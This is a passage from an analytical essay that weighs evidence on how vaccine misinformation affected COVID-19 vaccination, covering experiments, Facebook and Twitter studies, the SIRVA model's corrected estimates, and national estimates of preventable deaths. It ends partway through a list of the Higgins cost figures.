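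Before exposure, 54% of the British sample and 42.5% of the American sample said they would definitely take a vaccine to protect themselves. Compared with factual posts, misinformation lowered this share by 6.2 percentage points in the UK (uncertainty range 3.9 to 8.5) and 6.4 points in the United States (4.0 to 8.8). Willingness to take a vaccine to protect others fell by about as much, so concern for others did not obviously protect people against the false claims. Posts that sounded scientific were associated with larger falls.

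The worked example in the last section also used a six-point fall, but in vaccine coverage, whereas Loomba and colleagues measured the fall in people answering "yes, definitely". Their questionnaire also offered the answer "unsure but leaning towards yes". Someone who moved from the first answer to the second counts in full towards the six points, but may well have taken the vaccine when their turn came. The six-point fall in the experiment would lead to the example's 6,000 refusals only if everyone who stopped being certain went on to refuse.

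The result also dates from September 2020, when neither country had approved a vaccine. Opinions about a vaccine are probably easier to shift before it is available than after people have seen their neighbours take it and be fine. The result is therefore good evidence about the early months of a pandemic, when a vaccine is new, but weaker evidence about later months.

An experiment from later in the pandemic, in November 2022, suggests firmer opinions. For *The Resilience of Attitude Toward Vaccination*, Béchard, Gramaccia and colleagues (2024) worked with a journalist to write two versions of a news article about the side effects of mRNA vaccines. One followed journalistic standards, recommending vaccination while acknowledging risks such as myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. The other used slanted language to make the same risks look substantial. Each version was laid out both with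 and without colored graphs, and 525 English-speaking Canadians each read one of the four resulting articles.

Readers did find the information more tentative in one text than in the other, by 0.38 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. But their general attitude to vaccination was the main influence on that judgement, and the slant made less difference to people more strongly opposed to vaccines. Béchard and colleagues concluded that one misleading article may not be enough to change how hesitant somebody is.

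That conclusion is plausible, but the trial supports it weakly. The researchers measured general attitudes only after people had read the article, so the article could have influenced the attitudes that seemed unaffected by it. Everyone read something about side effects, so no group shows what people thought without reading an article.

The sample was also small, with about 260 people reading each writing style. By my calculation, a trial of this size had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall in the share of confident readers from 54% to 48%, which is about as large as the fall that Loomba and colleagues found in Britain. The Canadian result therefore doesn't rule out an effect as large as the British one.

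Accurate messages also seem to do little. The Communication Initiative summarizes experiments in which people read messages ranging from detailed tables of efficacy and side effects to a plain assurance that the vaccines were safe and effective. None of the messages substantially raised intention to take a COVID-19 vaccine, and there was no sign that any lowered it. If a few alarming posts can lower firm intention by six points while a full table of side effects doesn't lower it, then the harm comes from false or slanted content, and mentioning the risks is fairly harmless. However, the experiments used different people and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

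### Doubt from an official source

In all these experiments, the misleading material resembled a social media post or a news story. In November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put similar doubts on its own website. The old page had said that research showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage* (2025). The new page said that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, and that health authorities had ignored studies supporting one.

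The first of those statements is hard to refute if read literally, because no number of studies can rule out every possible effect. But it misleads by leaving out how much research has failed to find a link, which makes it vaccine-skeptical content even where it isn't strictly false.

Böhm, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, tested how the change affects readers. They had 2,989 US adults read the old statement, the new statement or neither. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, participants then rated their agreement with statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale. Those who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to take them and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever their politics.

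Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* reports that participants' intention to get vaccinated themselves fell. An adult can't develop autism from an infant vaccine, so the new statement gave them no direct reason to avoid their own shots. Their doubt seems to have spread from one claim about one group of vaccines to vaccination in general. BNITM's *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations*, an announcement from one researcher's institute, adds that readers became more sympathetic to ways of arguing typical of science denial, such as citing studies selectively or demanding impossible standards of proof. People who start arguing this way may also be easier to mislead about the next vaccine.

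The importance of these findings depends on the size of the effects, but the researchers' institutions announced only their direction. With about 1,000 people in each group, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation could be statistically significant. The contrast between the two statements may also be partly due to the old wording reassuring people, rather than entirely due to the new wording alarming them. This hardly matters to a health agency, because changing the page removes the old wording and adds the new, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know how much harm a misleading statement does to a person who would otherwise have read nothing.

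The loss of trust in the CDC is a societal harm even if it leads to no infections. It will make it harder for the agency to reach people in the next outbreak, including those who never saw the page. Lower trust may also limit the damage from the agency's own misleading statements. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Likely to Accept Guidance From AMA Than CDC* describes a survey taken a few days after the change. If the American Medical Association and the CDC disagreed about vaccine safety, 35% of adults said they would be more likely to follow the AMA, and 16% chose the CDC.

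KFF's polls give a rough check on whether beliefs changed nationally. In April 2025, before the CDC changed its page, 25% of adults thought it at least probably true that MMR vaccines had been proven to cause autism. In May 2026, six months after the change, 26% did. Most people don't read the CDC's website, and the polls may have missed some growth in suspicion because they asked whether a link had been "proven", while the new page claimed only that one was possible. Still, the clear effect researchers found among people they asked to read a statement is not visible in these national figures.

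This evidence is not a reason for health agencies to hide uncertainty. Stedtnitz et al. told people how uncertain the estimates of a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness and safety were, and found no significant fall in their intention to take it. That uncertainty was real, whereas the revised CDC page suggested doubt about a question that researchers had largely settled. In the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), the researchers make the same distinction and say that their study is not an argument against openness.

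### From intention to vaccination

The Berkeley example depends on people going unvaccinated, but all of these experiments measured beliefs or intentions. The most direct recent evidence on the gap between intention and vaccination comes from attempts to encourage vaccination. KFF describes a 2026 trial in which more than 1,200 parents either read public health materials about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer, or talked to a chatbot. Both groups became more willing to vaccinate their children. After 45 days, the effect remained only among parents who had read the materials, and neither approach meaningfully increased the number of children who got the vaccine. The researchers suspect that practical obstacles, such as arranging a visit to the pediatrician, stood in the way.

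Those obstacles may work differently for misinformation. A father who decides in favor of a vaccine still has to book the appointment and take time off work, but if he decides against it, he doesn't have to do anything. A fall in intention could therefore change behavior more easily than a rise does. However, schools and employers often require vaccination, and a doctor may persuade a hesitant parent. I know of no experiment that settles which effect is larger.

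KFF's figures for parents suggest that belief and behavior are only loosely linked. In the 2026 poll, 22% of parents said they had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine. Of these, 57% thought it at least probably true that MMR vaccines had been proven to cause autism, compared with 30% of parents who had kept their children up to date. KFF reports that the difference remains after adjusting for factors such as age, education and party.

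Turning these percentages around gives the share of parents in each camp who skipped or delayed a vaccine:

| Of every 1,000 parents | Skipped or delayed | Kept up to date | Share who skipped or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean towards the autism claim | 125 | 234 | 35% |
| Do not | 95 | 546 | 15% |

About two thirds of the parents who lean towards the claim have vaccinated on schedule anyway. As a crude estimate from the table, if the belief caused the entire difference between 35% and 15%, removing it would prevent about 72 of the 220 cases of skipping or delay, or a third. The true share is probably lower, because parents who distrust doctors may both believe the claim and avoid vaccines, and some who missed an appointment may have adopted the belief afterwards to justify missing it. Other false claims could account for more cases. Nearly half of the parents who had skipped or delayed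 a vaccine were in KFF's mixed group, so uncertainty may explain some decisions that firm belief doesn't.

How long the effect lasts is also unknown, because Loomba and colleagues questioned people immediately after showing them the posts, and Béchard and colleagues did the same with their article. An effect that fades within weeks will matter only for people who are about to decide whether to get vaccinated. A pandemic can put millions of people in that position at once, when a vaccine first becomes available, so the same false claim could do far more harm in one month than in another.

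Seeing misinformation once in an experiment is also unlike getting news in everyday life. Participants look at what the researchers give them, while people online can scroll past misinformation, and many never come across it. Heidi Larson, who worked on the 2021 experiment, acknowledged in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that the experiment could not replicate a real social media platform. Its results could overstate the effect of misinformation, but they could also understate it, since repeated exposure may do more than a single one.

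A hypothetical calculation shows how much these gaps matter. It takes the six-point fall at face value and assumes that half the town sees the false claims, half of the effect lasts until people have to decide, and half of those still affected refuse. Coverage then falls by 0.75 points instead of six, which in the worked example means 750 refusals and about 1,000 added infections instead of 6,000 and 7,810. These fractions are assumptions, not estimates, and repeated exposure could increase the total. The share of people who see the claims is the easiest of the three to measure, and Allen and colleagues measured it for Facebook users in the first months of the American vaccination campaign.

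## Platform data: what people saw and whether they were vaccinated

Facebook has released a dataset of links shared on the platform, with the number of views each received. Allen, Watts and Rand combined it with two experiments to estimate how far vaccine content on Facebook lowered Americans' intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They reasoned that a post can change behavior on a large scale only if many people see it and it persuades some of them, so they measured reach and persuasion separately and multiplied the two.

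### How the Facebook estimate works

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the first experiment, in which 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after seeing it, they answered questions about their willingness to take a vaccine. A single piece of misinformation lowered intention to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points on average. Loomba and colleagues had shown people five posts and found a fall of just over six points in firm intention, or about 1.3 points per post, so the two results are similar even though the questions differed. In the first experiment, the effect did not vary significantly with party, age or prior willingness, but it varied a lot between items, and not every false item lowered intentions.

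The second experiment tested 90 widely shared articles about vaccines on another 10,122 people, bringing the total to 18,725. A separate group rated each headline for how surprising, plausible and familiar it was, which party it favored, and whether it suggested the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the last rating consistently predicted how much a headline changed vaccination intentions. False headlines reduced intentions more on average, but falsity made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for how harmful a headline made the vaccine look. Whether the headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality site also made no significant difference.

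The 130 items in the two experiments amount to about 1% of the 13,206 links about the vaccine that people shared publicly more than 100 times between January and March 2021. Allen and colleagues used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of the others, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They then multiplied each link's predicted effect by its views and divided the total by the number of US Facebook users, roughly 233 million.

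According to CIDRAP's news report *Study*, links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were predicted to lower vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged vaccine-skeptical links were predicted to lower them by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. Flagged links received 8.7 million views, or one for every 27 users. At 1.5 points per view, that averages just under 0.06 points per user, close to the predicted 0.05. Flagged links lowered intentions more per view, but they made up only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views.

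One *Chicago Tribune* headline, "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said that nobody yet knew why the doctor had died, but as MIT Sloan points out, most people who see a headline on social media probably never open the article. A story's reach therefore mattered far more than whether it was false, and much of the predicted harm came from accurate stories that left a misleading impression.

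### What the estimate leaves open

An unflagged story can still be false, because fact-checkers can't read everything. Sites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the views, about 138 million, or 16 times as many as the flagged links. The 46-fold gap therefore overstates the difference between true and false stories, although VaccineNation reports that nearly all of the predicted effect came from mainstream sites.

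Flagged links may have done little damage partly because Facebook showed them to fewer people once fact-checkers had flagged them, so the low figure for these links doesn't show that fact-checking was pointless.

The 2.28-point estimate also leaves out any stories that made people more willing to get vaccinated. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) explains that Allen and colleagues limited this part of the calculation to links they predicted would increase hesitancy. The figure estimates what would have happened without those links, and the net effect of all vaccine news on Facebook would be smaller, or even positive.

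Multiplying by views also assumes that effects add up, so that the tenth alarming headline affects a reader as much as the first. Small prediction errors can also become large over billions of views. If the model made every link look a tenth of a point more damaging than it was, the total could be too high by as much as 1.2 points. But the dataset covers only links, which lowers the total by excluding photos, text posts and videos uploaded to Facebook itself. Allen and colleagues therefore regard their total as a lower bound.

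Finally, these are predicted changes in people's intention to get vaccinated. In an exploratory calculation, Allen and colleagues estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the skeptical content. Allen calls this a "back-of-the-envelope estimate", according to Penn Engineering. A 2.3-point fall in intention among 233 million Facebook users would mean about 5.4 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated, so the estimate of 3 million implies that a little over half of those people went unvaccinated as a result. That would have lowered coverage among Facebook users by 1.3 points, somewhat more than the 0.75 points in the hypothetical calculation at the end of the last section.

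The flagged links match the Berkeley example more closely because it concerns false information. If the same proportion of lost intentions became lost vaccinations, those links prevented about 65,000 vaccinations, not 3 million. The estimate of harm from "misinformation" on Facebook therefore depends heavily on whether the word covers the *Tribune* headline.

In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, Allen and Rand argue that researchers who study only obvious falsehoods avoid charges of bias but miss most of the problem. They suggest experiments to find out which stories give people false beliefs. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on how people respond to fake news, warns against concluding that mainstream outlets should not publish skeptical stories, because many criticisms of vaccines are legitimate and hiding them could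 deepen distrust. The doctor's death was real, and the CDC was investigating it. More modestly, Rand advises journalists to ask whether a headline is likely to leave readers with a false impression, as well as whether it is true.

### A few accounts on Twitter

Low-credibility sources were also a small part of what people shared on Twitter (now X). *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (Pierri, DeVerna and colleagues, 2023) covers 294 million English-language tweets about the vaccines from 2021. On a typical day, 1.31% of the tweets linked to low-credibility news sites and 7.53% to mainstream ones. The low-credibility share rose over the year, and the most popular of these sites had more reshares than the CDC or WHO.

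About 800 verified accounts received 35% of all reshares of misinformation on an average day. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., later the US health secretary, alone received over 13% of retweets. Iyer describes a similar pattern in a study by Baribi-Bartov and colleagues, who found that 0.3% of a panel of registered voters shared 80% of the fake news on Twitter before the 2020 election. This concentration matters for estimates of harm because people who follow such accounts may have already decided against vaccination, and more false posts would not reduce vaccinations among those who had.

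Labelling whole websites lets researchers measure misinformation in every state and compare it with vaccination records, but it is a crude way to find false claims. When Pierri and colleagues checked 50 links to low-credibility sites by hand, they judged 38 to be misinformation and seven to be factual, and could not classify the other five.

### Confounding by politics and distrust

Such comparisons are vulnerable to confounding, where a third factor causes both of the things being compared. Suppose links to dubious websites have no effect on whether people get vaccinated. Suppose also that half of people who distrust the medical establishment refuse the vaccine, compared with a tenth of everyone else, and that only the distrustful share the links. In a county where 10% of people are distrustful, 14% refuse. In a county where 40% are distrustful, 26% refuse, and four times as many people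 share the links. Comparing the two counties would show a strong relationship between misinformation and refusal, although neither had caused the other.

Politics can do the same, since Republicans were more likely to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine. Researchers can adjust for party by comparing places with similar election results, but this accounts only for the distrust that follows party lines. Residents of two counties that vote the same way may still differ a good deal in how much they trust doctors.

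Allen and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured persuasion because they assigned headlines at random, so distrustful people were as likely to see the neutral post as the false one. In the Facebook data, people's own interests influence what they see. The experimental effect was much the same whatever people had first intended, which reduces the concern, but the estimate of 3 million would still be too high if the views were concentrated among people who were certain to refuse vaccination.

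### States and counties

In *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal*, Pierri, Perry and colleagues (2022) located about 1.67 million Twitter users by state and calculated what proportion of each user's vaccine tweets between 4 January and 25 March 2021 linked to low-credibility sites. They then averaged these proportions for each state and compared the average with the number of vaccinations actually given there per day in the last week of the period.

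States with more misinformation had lower uptake (a correlation of −0.49), and the relationship remained after adjustment for Republican vote share. Each additional ten points of Republican vote share was associated with about 640 fewer vaccinations a day per million people. Misinformation and vote share together explained nearly half of the variation in uptake between states. The model predicted about 20% lower uptake at the highest state level of misinformation than at the lowest.

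For counties, Pierri and colleagues had data only on hesitancy, from a daily survey on Facebook. They compared 548 counties, adjusting for poverty, age, race and ethnicity, how rural each county was, COVID-19 deaths and party. Hesitancy rose with misinformation, mostly in Democratic counties, where it was about 67% higher at the highest level of misinformation than at the lowest. Hesitancy levelled off at about 30% of residents, which Republican counties had already reached. The pattern in Democratic counties suggests that party isn't the whole explanation. The same pattern could also arise if dubious links were a sign of how many distrustful people lived in an otherwise trusting county.

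To see whether misinformation or hesitancy came first, Pierri and colleagues used a Granger causality test. They predicted each day's hesitancy in a region from its hesitancy over the previous six days, then added the region's misinformation over the same six days and checked whether the predictions improved. To see how much improvement might occur by chance, they shuffled the misinformation data 10,000 times and repeated the calculation. Recent misinformation improved the predictions for counties (p < 0.001), with a lag of two to six days, but the result for states narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.0519).

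The test deals fairly well with stable differences such as party, because the researchers standardized the data and removed each region's trend before running it. It can't exclude a cause that changes from day to day. If a local station reports an alarming side effect on Monday, residents might post dubious links that evening and say in a survey on Thursday that they no longer want the vaccine. The links would then predict the hesitancy without causing it. Pierri and colleagues accept that they could not rule out confounding, and that people who are already hesitant may be more likely to post misinformation. The researchers also measured what people shared rather than what they saw.

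The timing of the data also weakens the uptake result. In the last week of March 2021, most states had not yet opened vaccination to all adults, so a low vaccination rate could reflect eligibility rules or a shortage of appointments. Pierri and colleagues argue that uptake was generally lower in states with more hesitancy (a correlation of −0.71), which suggests that demand mattered more than supply.

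Another state-level study found no significant correlation between vaccination rates and the percentage of users who spread fake news, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *What led to negative COVID-19 vaccine perceptions on Twitter*. The study had only 10,925 such users, or about 200 per state, so it could easily have missed a relationship of the size that Pierri and colleagues found.

Economists often deal with confounding by looking for an instrument, something that changes exposure but has no other connection with the outcome. *Vax Populi*, a working paper on routine childhood vaccination in Italy, finds one in who follows whom on Twitter. If Anna follows Bruno and Bruno follows Carla, but Anna doesn't follow Carla, then Carla's opinions should reach Anna only through Bruno. Carla's tweets can therefore help separate Bruno's influence on Anna from whatever Anna and Bruno have in common.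 The method fails if all three already share the same distrust, as friends of friends often do.

### The SIRVA model

Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) tried to follow the chain from tweets to vaccinations, cases and deaths. They added two groups to the SIR model, people who have been vaccinated (V) and susceptible people who are unwilling to be (A), and called the result SIRVA. For each county the daily changes are:

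- change in S = −β × S × I/N − ν × S × (1 − α)
- change in I = β × S × I/N − ρ × I
- change in R = ρ × I
- change in V = ν × S × (1 − α)
- change in α = γ × (1 − α)

S, I, R and V are numbers of people here, and N is the county's population. α is the share of susceptible people who are unwilling, so A = α × S. Willing people get vaccinated at the rate ν. The recovery rate is now ρ, and γ has a new meaning, the rate at which willing people become unwilling. It has two parts:

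γ = γₚ + γₑ × E

E is the county's exposure to antivaccine tweets over the previous eight days, γₑ is the effect of that exposure, and γₚ covers everything else that turned people against the vaccine. If γₑ is above zero, people in more exposed counties turned against the vaccine faster.

To measure exposure, Bollenbacher and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize antivaccine tweets and applied it to 26 million tweets that they could assign to a county. It labelled 2.2 million as antivaccine. They then counted how often users in each county retweeted COVID-related posts from every other county, and used these counts to weight the number of antivaccine tweets from each. For example, if 80% of a county's retweets come from a county that produced 100 antivaccine tweets in the period, and 20% from one that produced 600, the weighted average is 200. If the retweeting county has 100,000 people,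 its exposure is 200 divided by 100,000, or 0.002.

In symbols, if Tⱼ is the number of antivaccine tweets from county j and Wᵢⱼ is the number of times county i retweeted county j, then

Eᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) × Σⱼ(Wᵢⱼ × Tⱼ) / ΣⱼWᵢⱼ

They fitted the model to records of cases and vaccinations in 400 randomly chosen counties between February and August 2021. The preprint put γₑ at 0.21. At that value, about four in every 10,000 willing people in the example county turned against the vaccine each day because of tweets.

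### What has to be true for the effect to be causal

Bollenbacher and colleagues accounted for prior distrust by estimating a separate starting level of unwillingness for each county, and for general drift in opinion by including a national term, γₚ. Because unwilling people may seek out antivaccine tweets, they also compared exposures at a given level of unwillingness.

Confounding could still arise if opinion was hardening faster in some counties for reasons unrelated to Twitter. They argue that the exposure measure is specific to Twitter. The retweet network did not correlate with a map of Facebook friendships, so a rumor that spread through Facebook or between neighbors should not produce the same pattern. The effect also disappeared when they shuffled the exposure data among counties.

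The shuffling test is weaker than it looks, because any county characteristic that correlates with exposure would also pass it. Population could be one, since the formula divides by the number of residents and so tends to count small counties as highly exposed. Small counties are often rural, and vaccination there may have slowed for other reasons. The model also has no term for party. A Republican county can start with more unwilling people, but apart from the effect of tweets, willingness to vaccinate has to change at the same rate there as in a Democratic county.

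The model also uses the same vaccination rate ν for every county at any given time. If people in one county found it harder to get to a clinic, the model would treat them as unwilling. Bollenbacher and colleagues assume that nothing affected both vaccine supply and exposure to the tweets. According to the revised supplement, they also had to restrict ν in advance because they could not otherwise estimate it separately from γₑ.

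Another problem is that the equation lets α rise only when people change their minds, when α should also rise as willing people get vaccinated. If 30 of 100 susceptible people are unwilling and 40 of the willing ones get vaccinated, 60 susceptible people remain and 30 of them are unwilling, so α has risen from 30% to 50% although nobody has changed their mind. The national parameters may absorb most of this error, but if the more exposed counties also had more unwilling people at the start, some of it would inflate γₑ.

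### From 750,000 refusals to 14,000

The 2024 preprint attributed about 750,000 vaccine refusals (95% credible interval 572,000 to 926,000), 29,000 cases and 430 deaths to antivaccine tweets. *Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths*, the version published in January 2026, gives about 14,000 refusals, 545 cases and 8 deaths. The estimated number of refusals fell by a factor of more than 50, while γₑ hardly changed. According to notes on Fabio Giglietto's site, γₑ is 0.18 in the published version.

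Bollenbacher and colleagues changed their equations between the preprint and the revised version. In the preprint, they calculated how many vaccinations a day a county lost for each unit of exposure, averaged this across counties weighted by population, and got 757. They then applied that figure to every county, regardless of size. In the revised version, they divide by population before averaging, so the effect is a rate per resident.

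Multiplying a population-weighted county average by the number of counties can greatly overstate the total. Suppose one county has a million people and 100 others have 10,000 each, all are equally exposed, and the exposure prevents three vaccinations per 10,000 residents. The large county loses 300 vaccinations and each small one loses three, for a total of 600. Because half the population lives in the large county, the weighted average is about 150 per county. Multiplying that by 101 counties gives about 15,300, some 25 times the true total.

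The correction was needed, but the new figure is probably too low, judging by a second calculation with the same model. In that calculation, which the revised supplement still describes, Bollenbacher and colleagues ran SIRVA with all exposure set to zero, and the result differed from the real data by 980,000 vaccinations. They call this compatible with their main estimate, which was reasonable when that estimate was 750,000 but makes no sense now that it is 14,000.

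The gap probably arises because the main formula counts only the effect of one day's exposure on the next day's vaccinations. In SIRVA, people who have become unwilling stay unwilling, so they miss every later chance to be vaccinated. If 0.5% of willing people get vaccinated each day and 1,000 people turn against the vaccine on the first day, the formula counts five lost vaccinations, but about 620 of the 1,000 would otherwise have been vaccinated by the end of the 192 days. If people turn against the vaccine at a steady pace over that period, the full loss is about 70 times what the formula counts, which is also roughly the ratio of 980,000 to 14,000. Daily vaccination rates between 0.25% and 1% give ratios from about 55 to 80.

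| | 2024 preprint | 2026 publication | Simulation without tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinations lost | 750,000 | 14,086 | 980,000 |
| Cases among those people | 29,000 | 545 | about 38,000 |
| Deaths among those people | 430 | 8 | about 560 |

The cases and deaths in the last column are the simulated figure multiplied by the paper's rates for unvaccinated people, which were 3,870 cases and 57 deaths per 100,000 over the six months. Vaccination would have prevented about 93% of the cases and 94% of the deaths, so all three columns slightly overstate the avoidable harm.

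The figure of 14,000 is therefore poor evidence that antivaccine tweets were nearly harmless. But 980,000 isn't reliable either, because it depends on the same γₑ, which confounding may have inflated. The credible intervals don't help, because they cover only uncertainty about the parameters and assume that the model and the arithmetic are right. That is why the corrected estimate could fall so far outside the original interval. Even the simulated figure is small compared with the 27 million Americans who, according to the preprint's model, became unwilling to be vaccinated over those six months.

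These estimates include cases and deaths only among the people who refused vaccination. Bollenbacher and colleagues did not count anyone those people infected, or anyone who fell ill after 9 August 2021, when the Delta variant was still spreading and most of the refusers were presumably still unvaccinated.

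## Models of deaths and hospital bills caused by refusal

The Twitter estimate worked forward from posts to deaths, whereas most national estimates start with death records. Researchers count the unvaccinated people who died of COVID-19, then estimate how many would have lived if they had been vaccinated. A few also estimate how many of those people had refused the vaccine because they believed something false. Death records don't record what people believed, so any figure for deaths caused by misinformation needs an attributable share from another source.

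### Why the gap in death rates isn't the vaccine's effect

As of December 2022, the estimated US death rate from COVID-19 was 271 per 100,000 unvaccinated people and 82 per 100,000 fully vaccinated people. Sule, DaCosta and colleagues (2023) quote these rates in *Communication of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media by Physicians in the US*. The rate was 70% lower among vaccinated people, but the two groups also differed in ways unrelated to vaccination.

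Vaccinated people tended to be older, as Science Feedback points out, and so had a higher risk of dying. This age difference alone can hide much of a vaccine's benefit. Suppose a vaccine cuts everybody's risk of death by 80%, from 1,000 to 200 per 100,000 among older people and from 50 to 10 among younger people. If 60% of vaccinated people are older but only 20% of unvaccinated people are, the overall death rates per 100,000 are 124 for vaccinated people and 240 for unvaccinated people, and the vaccine seems to cut deaths by only 48%.

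Differences in health can bias estimates the other way, by making refusal look deadlier than it was. An Austrian study of people who had already had COVID-19, *Effectiveness of the First and Second Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Vaccine Dose*, examined deaths from causes other than COVID-19 in the last three months of 2021. A COVID-19 vaccine should have little effect on deaths from cancer or car crashes, but after adjustment for age, sex and nursing home residence, people with two doses died of these other causes at 0.64 times the rate of the unvaccinated. They were probably healthier to begin with, although doctors may also have recorded some COVID-19 deaths under other causes.

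Without any adjustment, the ratio was 1.07 because the vaccinated were healthier for their age but also older, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. Adjusting for age alone can therefore bias a comparison more than making no adjustment. Earlier infections complicate the comparison further because they left unvaccinated survivors with some immunity.

### How many deaths followed from refusal

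*Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States* (Jia, Hanage and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many deaths vaccination would have prevented in each age group each week. It subtracts the death rate among adults with at least a full primary course from the rate among unvaccinated adults, then multiplies the difference by the number of unvaccinated adults. For example, if a million people aged 65 to 79 are unvaccinated and die at a rate of 20 per 100,000 in a given week, compared with 2 per 100,000 among the vaccinated, the estimate is 180 preventable deaths in that group that week.

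The data came from 30 states and cities with 68% of the US population. Scaling up to the whole country gave an estimate of 232,000 preventable deaths (95% confidence interval 214,000 to 250,000) between 30 May 2021 and 3 September 2022. About 144,000 of these deaths occurred before early December 2021. People aged 65 or over accounted for 59% of the total and people under 50 for 13%.

KFF's *COVID-19 preventable mortality* gives almost the same number for a shorter period, at least 234,000 deaths from June 2021 to March 2022, or 60% of all adult COVID-19 deaths in that time. KFF multiplied deaths among unvaccinated adults by the CDC's estimate of the vaccine's effectiveness against death. According to Common Dreams (2022), this was 91% for the second half of 2021 and 79% for early 2022. If 8,000 unvaccinated adults died of COVID-19 in a month in late 2021, KFF would count 7,280 of those deaths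 as preventable.

The two estimates are not fully independent, because both use CDC records of deaths by vaccination status from largely the same places. Both may also be slightly too high if vaccinated Americans were healthier for their age. If they would have died at 0.64 times the usual rate even without the vaccine, as in Austria, an apparent effectiveness of 91% would really be about 86%, and 79% would be about 67%. KFF's count would then fall by about 6% for 2021 and 15% for early 2022, leaving around 200,000 deaths.

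The largest of the three estimates, 319,000, comes from Brown University and Microsoft. In *Estimating Vaccine-Preventable COVID-19 Deaths Under Counterfactual Vaccination Scenarios in the United States*, Zhong, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2022) estimated how many deaths would have been avoided if each state had kept up its fastest pace of vaccination, once reached, until every adult had a full course. The total was about half of the 641,000 COVID-19 deaths between January 2021 and April 2022. The estimate falls to 225,000 with 90% of adults vaccinated and to 178,000 with 85%. These scenarios match the range that the National Academies cite, from 178,000 to more than 300,000 lives.

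Cynthia Cox, who worked on KFF's estimate, told NPR (2022) that differences in method may explain why Brown's is higher. Jia and colleagues point instead to the dates covered, since both their estimate and Brown's average about 20,000 deaths a month up to April 2022. But Brown's average includes the first months of 2021, when doses were scarce and the scenario could hardly differ from what happened. Brown's 319,000 deaths average about 25,000 a month when spread over the year or so after supplies became plentiful, so the methods probably do produce different results.

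Jia and colleagues state that they counted only the benefit to the people who would have been vaccinated, not the infections this would have prevented in others. KFF's method has the same limit. Brown's seems to as well, because each extra percentage point of coverage saves about 9,400 lives whether it comes just above 85% or just below 100%. If the calculation had included contagion, the gain per point would probably vary, as it did in the SIR examples. These estimates of preventable deaths leave out a vaccinated grandmother who died after catching the virus from her unvaccinated grandson.

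"Refusal" is also an imprecise word for what the estimates measure, because they include the deaths of people who were unvaccinated for other reasons. Free shots were available to every American adult by June 2021, but some people couldn't take time off work or get to a clinic.

### From refusal to misinformation

Deaths caused by refusal are easy to confuse with deaths caused by misinformation. In *Vaccines could have prevented nearly a quarter-million US COVID-19 deaths, study finds*, Lynas (2022) notes that KFF does not attribute its 234,000 deaths to misinformation. But a few sentences later he holds anti-vaccination campaigners responsible for "at a minimum hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths". Aubrey cited Brown's figure of 319,000 in a radio report, *How vaccine misinformation made the COVID-19 death toll worse*. She also blamed inequalities in health care, but a listener could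 easily have thought that misinformation caused all 319,000 deaths.

A center at Johns Hopkins University was more cautious. It assumed that misinformation and disinformation caused 5% to 30% of the harm from people choosing not to be vaccinated, which works out to 2 to 12 million unvaccinated people, according to Epidemiology Monitor's *Hopkins Center Makes Visible The Harms And Costs Of Bad Information*. Applying that range to the 232,000 deaths gives about 12,000 to 70,000 deaths caused by misinformation and disinformation. The share is much more uncertain than the total number of deaths, which has a confidence interval of only about 8% either way.

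Surveys offer a way to calculate a share instead of assuming one. If a false belief is what makes believers refuse more often than other people do, then

attributable share = (share of refusers who hold the belief) × (1 − refusal rate among non-believers / refusal rate among believers)

The second factor accounts for believers who would have refused anyway. A survey of 28,175 people, *Vaccine-related misinformation and attitude toward COVID-19 vaccination in Japan*, found that 36.6% of those unwilling to be vaccinated agreed with at least one of seven false statements about the vaccines, as did 8.1% of those already vaccinated. The vaccinated group was so much larger that it contained nearly three times as many believers as the unwilling group. Excluding people who were undecided or still waiting, about 26% of believers refused, compared with 5% of non-believers. The attributable share is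 then 0.366 × (1 − 5/26), or roughly 30%.

The same reasoning applied to KFF's survey of parents gives about a third. Both results may be too high because of distrust of doctors, but they could also be too low because the surveys left out some false claims.

### The $2 billion estimate

The main US estimate for misinformation itself is a model by Higgins, Lee and colleagues (2026), published in *Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines Cost the United States $2 Billion from Hospitalizations*. It is the source of the 45,000 deaths that Tavares cites. For 2021, they attribute the following to vaccine hesitancy fueled by misinformation:

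- 2.3 million cases (range 2.04 to 2.5 million)
- 66,000 hospitalizations (59,300 to 72,500)
- 45,000 deaths (40,800 to 50,000)
- $2 billion in hospital costs ($1.79 to $2.33 billion)

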